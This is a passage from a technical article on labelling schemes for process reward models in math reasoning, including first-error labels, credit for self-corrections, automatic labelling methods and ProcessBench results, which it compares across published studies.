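Uesato and colleagues define the first rule's label as a statement about all the steps so far. Under that definition, the label for step 6 is accurate, because the first six steps aren't all correct. It becomes false if a developer uses it to judge step 6 alone, or to judge whether the calculation is now on track.

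A missing label can also become a "wrong" label later. For one comparison, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, took solutions from PRM800K and labelled the first error and every step after it as incorrect. Someone with only the converted file couldn't tell which of those labels came from a person.

How a developer combines step scores also matters. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If step 3 gets 0.1, the whole solution gets at most 0.1, even if later steps correct the error. Yang and colleagues use the last step's score when they choose between complete solutions, so a corrected solution can score well. Labels that give credit for corrections would have little effect if the developer then multiplied the scores.

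### How existing models judge corrected solutions

Yang and colleagues tested three existing reward models on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no errors in any step. In the other, the solutions contained errors that the model had later corrected. The table gives the share that each reward model accepted as correct:

| Reward model | No errors | Corrected errors | Drop |
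|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 34 points |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 52 points |

The drops are large, especially for the last two. But a model that has learned to assess whether every step so far is correct should reject a corrected solution, so part of the drop reflects a different definition of "correct". The three models' developers also produced their labels differently. MathShepherd's labels came from sampling continuations of each step and checking their final answers. The test therefore shows that these models are risky to use for judging self-correcting solutions, but it doesn't show how much of that risk is due to first-error labels.

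### What labels after the first error add

Yang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 label training solutions under their own rule, and trained a reward model on 1.7 million examples. It reached an F1 score of 0.828 on individual steps, compared with 0.768 for the best existing model. The 0.768 may be less impressive than it looks, because the precision and recall of another model in the comparison imply that up to 62% of the test steps were correct. At 62%, marking every step as correct would score 0.76.

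They also used the reward model to guide a search with eight candidates for each next step. The search solved 75.0% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, it solved five and the best alternative solved four.

These results can't be credited to the labelling rule alone. The new model had a large training set of long, self-correcting solutions, while the existing datasets contain shorter ones. It also learned from o1's labels, and o1 helped label the test steps, so if the model had learned o1's mistakes, repeating them could raise its score. Human reviewers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, but they saw o1's explanations, which may have swayed them.

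The same paper has a better test of the rule. The researchers trained on the same solutions with every label after the first error removed, and then again with extra solutions to make up for the lost labels. Each reward model chose the best of several complete solutions to the MATH500 problems:

| Solutions to choose from | Labels cut at the first error | Cut, with extra solutions | All steps labelled |
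|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| 16 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Cutting the labels lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.2 points. With the extra solutions, the gap disappeared, and both versions averaged about 78.5%. On MATH500, the later labels seem to have helped mainly by providing more training data per solution. The full labels did better on AIME, but only by one or two problems out of 30.

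This test covered only choosing between finished solutions. A search should depend more on recognising corrections, because the reward model has to decide partway through a solution which attempts to continue.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, tested that more directly. Their reward model estimates two probabilities for each step t. The break probability α is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the repair probability β is the chance that it fixes an existing one. If g is the probability that the reasoning is sound, then

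$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the model gives steps 3 and 8 of the kettle calculation a break probability of 0.9, gives step 6 a repair probability of 0.8, and sets all the others to 0. The score starts at 1, falls to 0.1 at step 3, rises to 0.82 at step 6 and falls to 0.08 at step 8. With every repair probability fixed at 0, the score stays at 0.1 from step 3 to step 7 and drops to 0.01 at step 8. A search using that version would have no reason to prefer the correction at step 6 to another step based on 20 kettles.

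Gan and colleagues trained both versions:

| Use of the reward model | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between complete solutions | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Guiding a search | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| Finding the first error (ProcessBench) | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.4 | 63.2 |

As expected, the largest loss was in search, at 3.3 points. The model's human labels, from PRM800K, stopped at the first error, so it must have learned about repairs mainly from a second set of solutions labelled only by their final answers. The comparison therefore also changes what a model learns from those labels. When a solution corrects an error and reaches the right answer, a model that can't represent the repair learns that none of the steps was wrong. Some of the loss in search may come from this mistake in training.

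### The case for judging the solution so far

A good argument for the first-error rule is that the steps after an error can be hard to label. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a step that finds x = 2 when x is 3. The next steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value. Step 4 of the kettle calculation is similar, since 20 × £12 is £240 but there were never 20 kettles to sell. One annotator could reasonably mark it right and another wrong.

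A published example from Yang and colleagues has the same difficulty. A model comparing the speeds of five runners inverts the division for one of them at step 5. At step 6 it calculates three other speeds more or less correctly and ranks all five runners. The o1 annotator marked all of step 6 wrong because the ranking used the incorrect speed from step 5.

Jia and colleagues conclude that a label should describe the whole solution up to a given step. If y is 1 when the first t steps contain an error and 0 when they don't, then

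$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t$$

because adding a step can't remove an error from the text before it. Every step then has a definite label, and finding the first error is enough to fill in all of them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives the same reason for using only the first error.

This also lets Jia and colleagues train without any step labels. They assume that a solution reaches a wrong answer exactly when it contains an error, so they label the whole solution by its final answer, and their method learns which steps are at fault. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines an incorrect step using a similar assumption.

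The assumption fails when a solution corrects its own error or reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found errors in only 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, but in 51.8% of those to the hardest competition problems. To test how much such cases matter, Jia and colleagues replaced a fifth of their correct training solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct. Their model's score for finding first errors fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring for first errors, but the test didn't measure how the model treats a correction.

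For solutions with corrections, they suggest removing whatever the model has retracted and judging only the reasoning that remains. In the kettle calculation, step 6 would replace steps 3 to 5, and the remaining steps would be sound until step 8. The third rule gives the same labels. The suggestion is so far only conceptual, and somebody would still have to decide what a model has retracted when it doesn't say so.

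In some kinds of work, an early error doesn't make later steps wrong. A wrong incubation time in a laboratory protocol, for instance, needn't affect a later instruction about labelling the tubes. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks such protocols, therefore doesn't automatically mark every step after an error as wrong, and it allows several wrong steps in one protocol. Each wrong step still gets only one primary error type.

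### Which purposes first-error labels suit

First-error labels work well when any error disqualifies the result. Uesato and colleagues lowered the share of right-answer solutions with a reasoning mistake from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%. They wanted to reduce this share partly because such solutions could confuse students.

Mathematical proofs are another suitable case. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, label proofs with Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics, and mark the first failing step and all later ones incorrect. For a flawed proof, their training reward is

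$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where R_c and R_i are the shares of correct and incorrect steps that the model labels as such, and v is 1 if its overall verdict is right. If the kettle calculation were in this dataset, a model that recognised the correction and marked steps 6 and 7 right would match only six of the eight "incorrect" labels. Its reward would be 0.825 instead of 1. That hardly matters for finished proofs, which should contain no retracted steps, but it would discourage a model from recognising corrections in rough working.

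The rule can also give partial credit for a good start. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method whose reward for a wrong answer depends on the share of steps before the first error. That share is 2 out of 10 for the kettle calculation, with or without the correction.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to correct itself by teaching it to prefer, after a wrong step, a continuation that corrects the error to one that carries on with it. After step 3, for example, the model should prefer something like step 6 to step 4. First-error labels can't supply this preference, because the first rule labels both steps wrong and the second gives neither a label.

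The first-error rule also works poorly for searches over long, self-correcting solutions. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents it as an advantage that its reward model's score drops at the first error and stays low. This is useful if the solution never recovers, but if the language model often corrects its own errors, the search may discard an attempt just before the correction.

### When a correction hides an earlier error

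The first rule gives no credit for correcting a mistake, but automatic labels can fail in the opposite direction, by marking a mistaken step right because it was corrected later. In a common method, a language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as right if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. Suppose the shop's model continues from step 3, corrects 40 − 30 to 10 and ends with £270. The method would then label step 3 right, even though it contains the mistake.

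In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a second language model read the successful continuations. If a continuation had explicitly corrected the step in question, they counted it as a failure. With a small model as the judge, this raised the labels' F1 score against human labels by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations.

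They then trained reward models with 7 billion parameters. The average ProcessBench score was 30.4 with the original labels and 44.3 with the filtered ones. It reached 57.4 when they also replaced labels that strongly disagreed with the reward model's predictions and retrained the model several times. The filter therefore accounts for about half of the total gain. Replacing labels and retraining also addresses sound steps that were labeled "wrong" only because every continuation failed later on.

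### Where ProcessBench stands now

For each of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, a model has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark's score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. Simple guessing doesn't work on ProcessBench, unlike on some benchmarks for agent failures. Naagarajan and Streif found that the best rule based on a step's position scored 19% to 23% on three subsets, no better than chance, while two fairly small language models scored 32% to 52%.

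Even experts can disagree about which step contains the first error. Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics judged each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators had all agreed on 67% of those for grade-school problems and 48% of those for the hardest set. Labeling only the first error avoids disputes about later steps, but plenty of disagreement remains, and the benchmark leaves out the most disputed cases.

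Current models are close together near the top. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published these results in October 2026, along with scores for grading proofs of olympiad problems as fully correct or not:

| Model | ProcessBench | Grading olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| Small model trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 57.0 |
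| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Small model trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 66.4 |

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on labels from 2023 nearly matches the best commercial models on ProcessBench but is far behind them on proofs. A high ProcessBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model can check difficult mathematics.

Some of the remaining differences may come from labelling conventions. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while the LeanPRM labels can be stricter. Benchmarks also differ in how they treat steps after the first error. PRMBench's default score treats only the faulty steps themselves as wrong, so it would penalise a model for marking every later step wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore replaced that score with accuracy on the first error.

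### Keeping both kinds of label

A team that doesn't yet know how it will use its labels can ask two questions about each step. Does the step introduce an error? After the step, does the solution still rely on an error? For the kettle calculation, the first answer is "yes" at steps 3 and 8, and the second is "yes" at steps 3 to 5 and 8 to 10. A short program can produce all three columns of labels from these answers.

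The extra work for annotators is reading past the first error. To check whether this is worthwhile, the team can have them read a hundred or so flawed solutions to the end and count the successful corrections. If there are hardly any, annotators can stop at the first error in the remaining solutions, but the team should leave the later steps blank in the file rather than mark them wrong.
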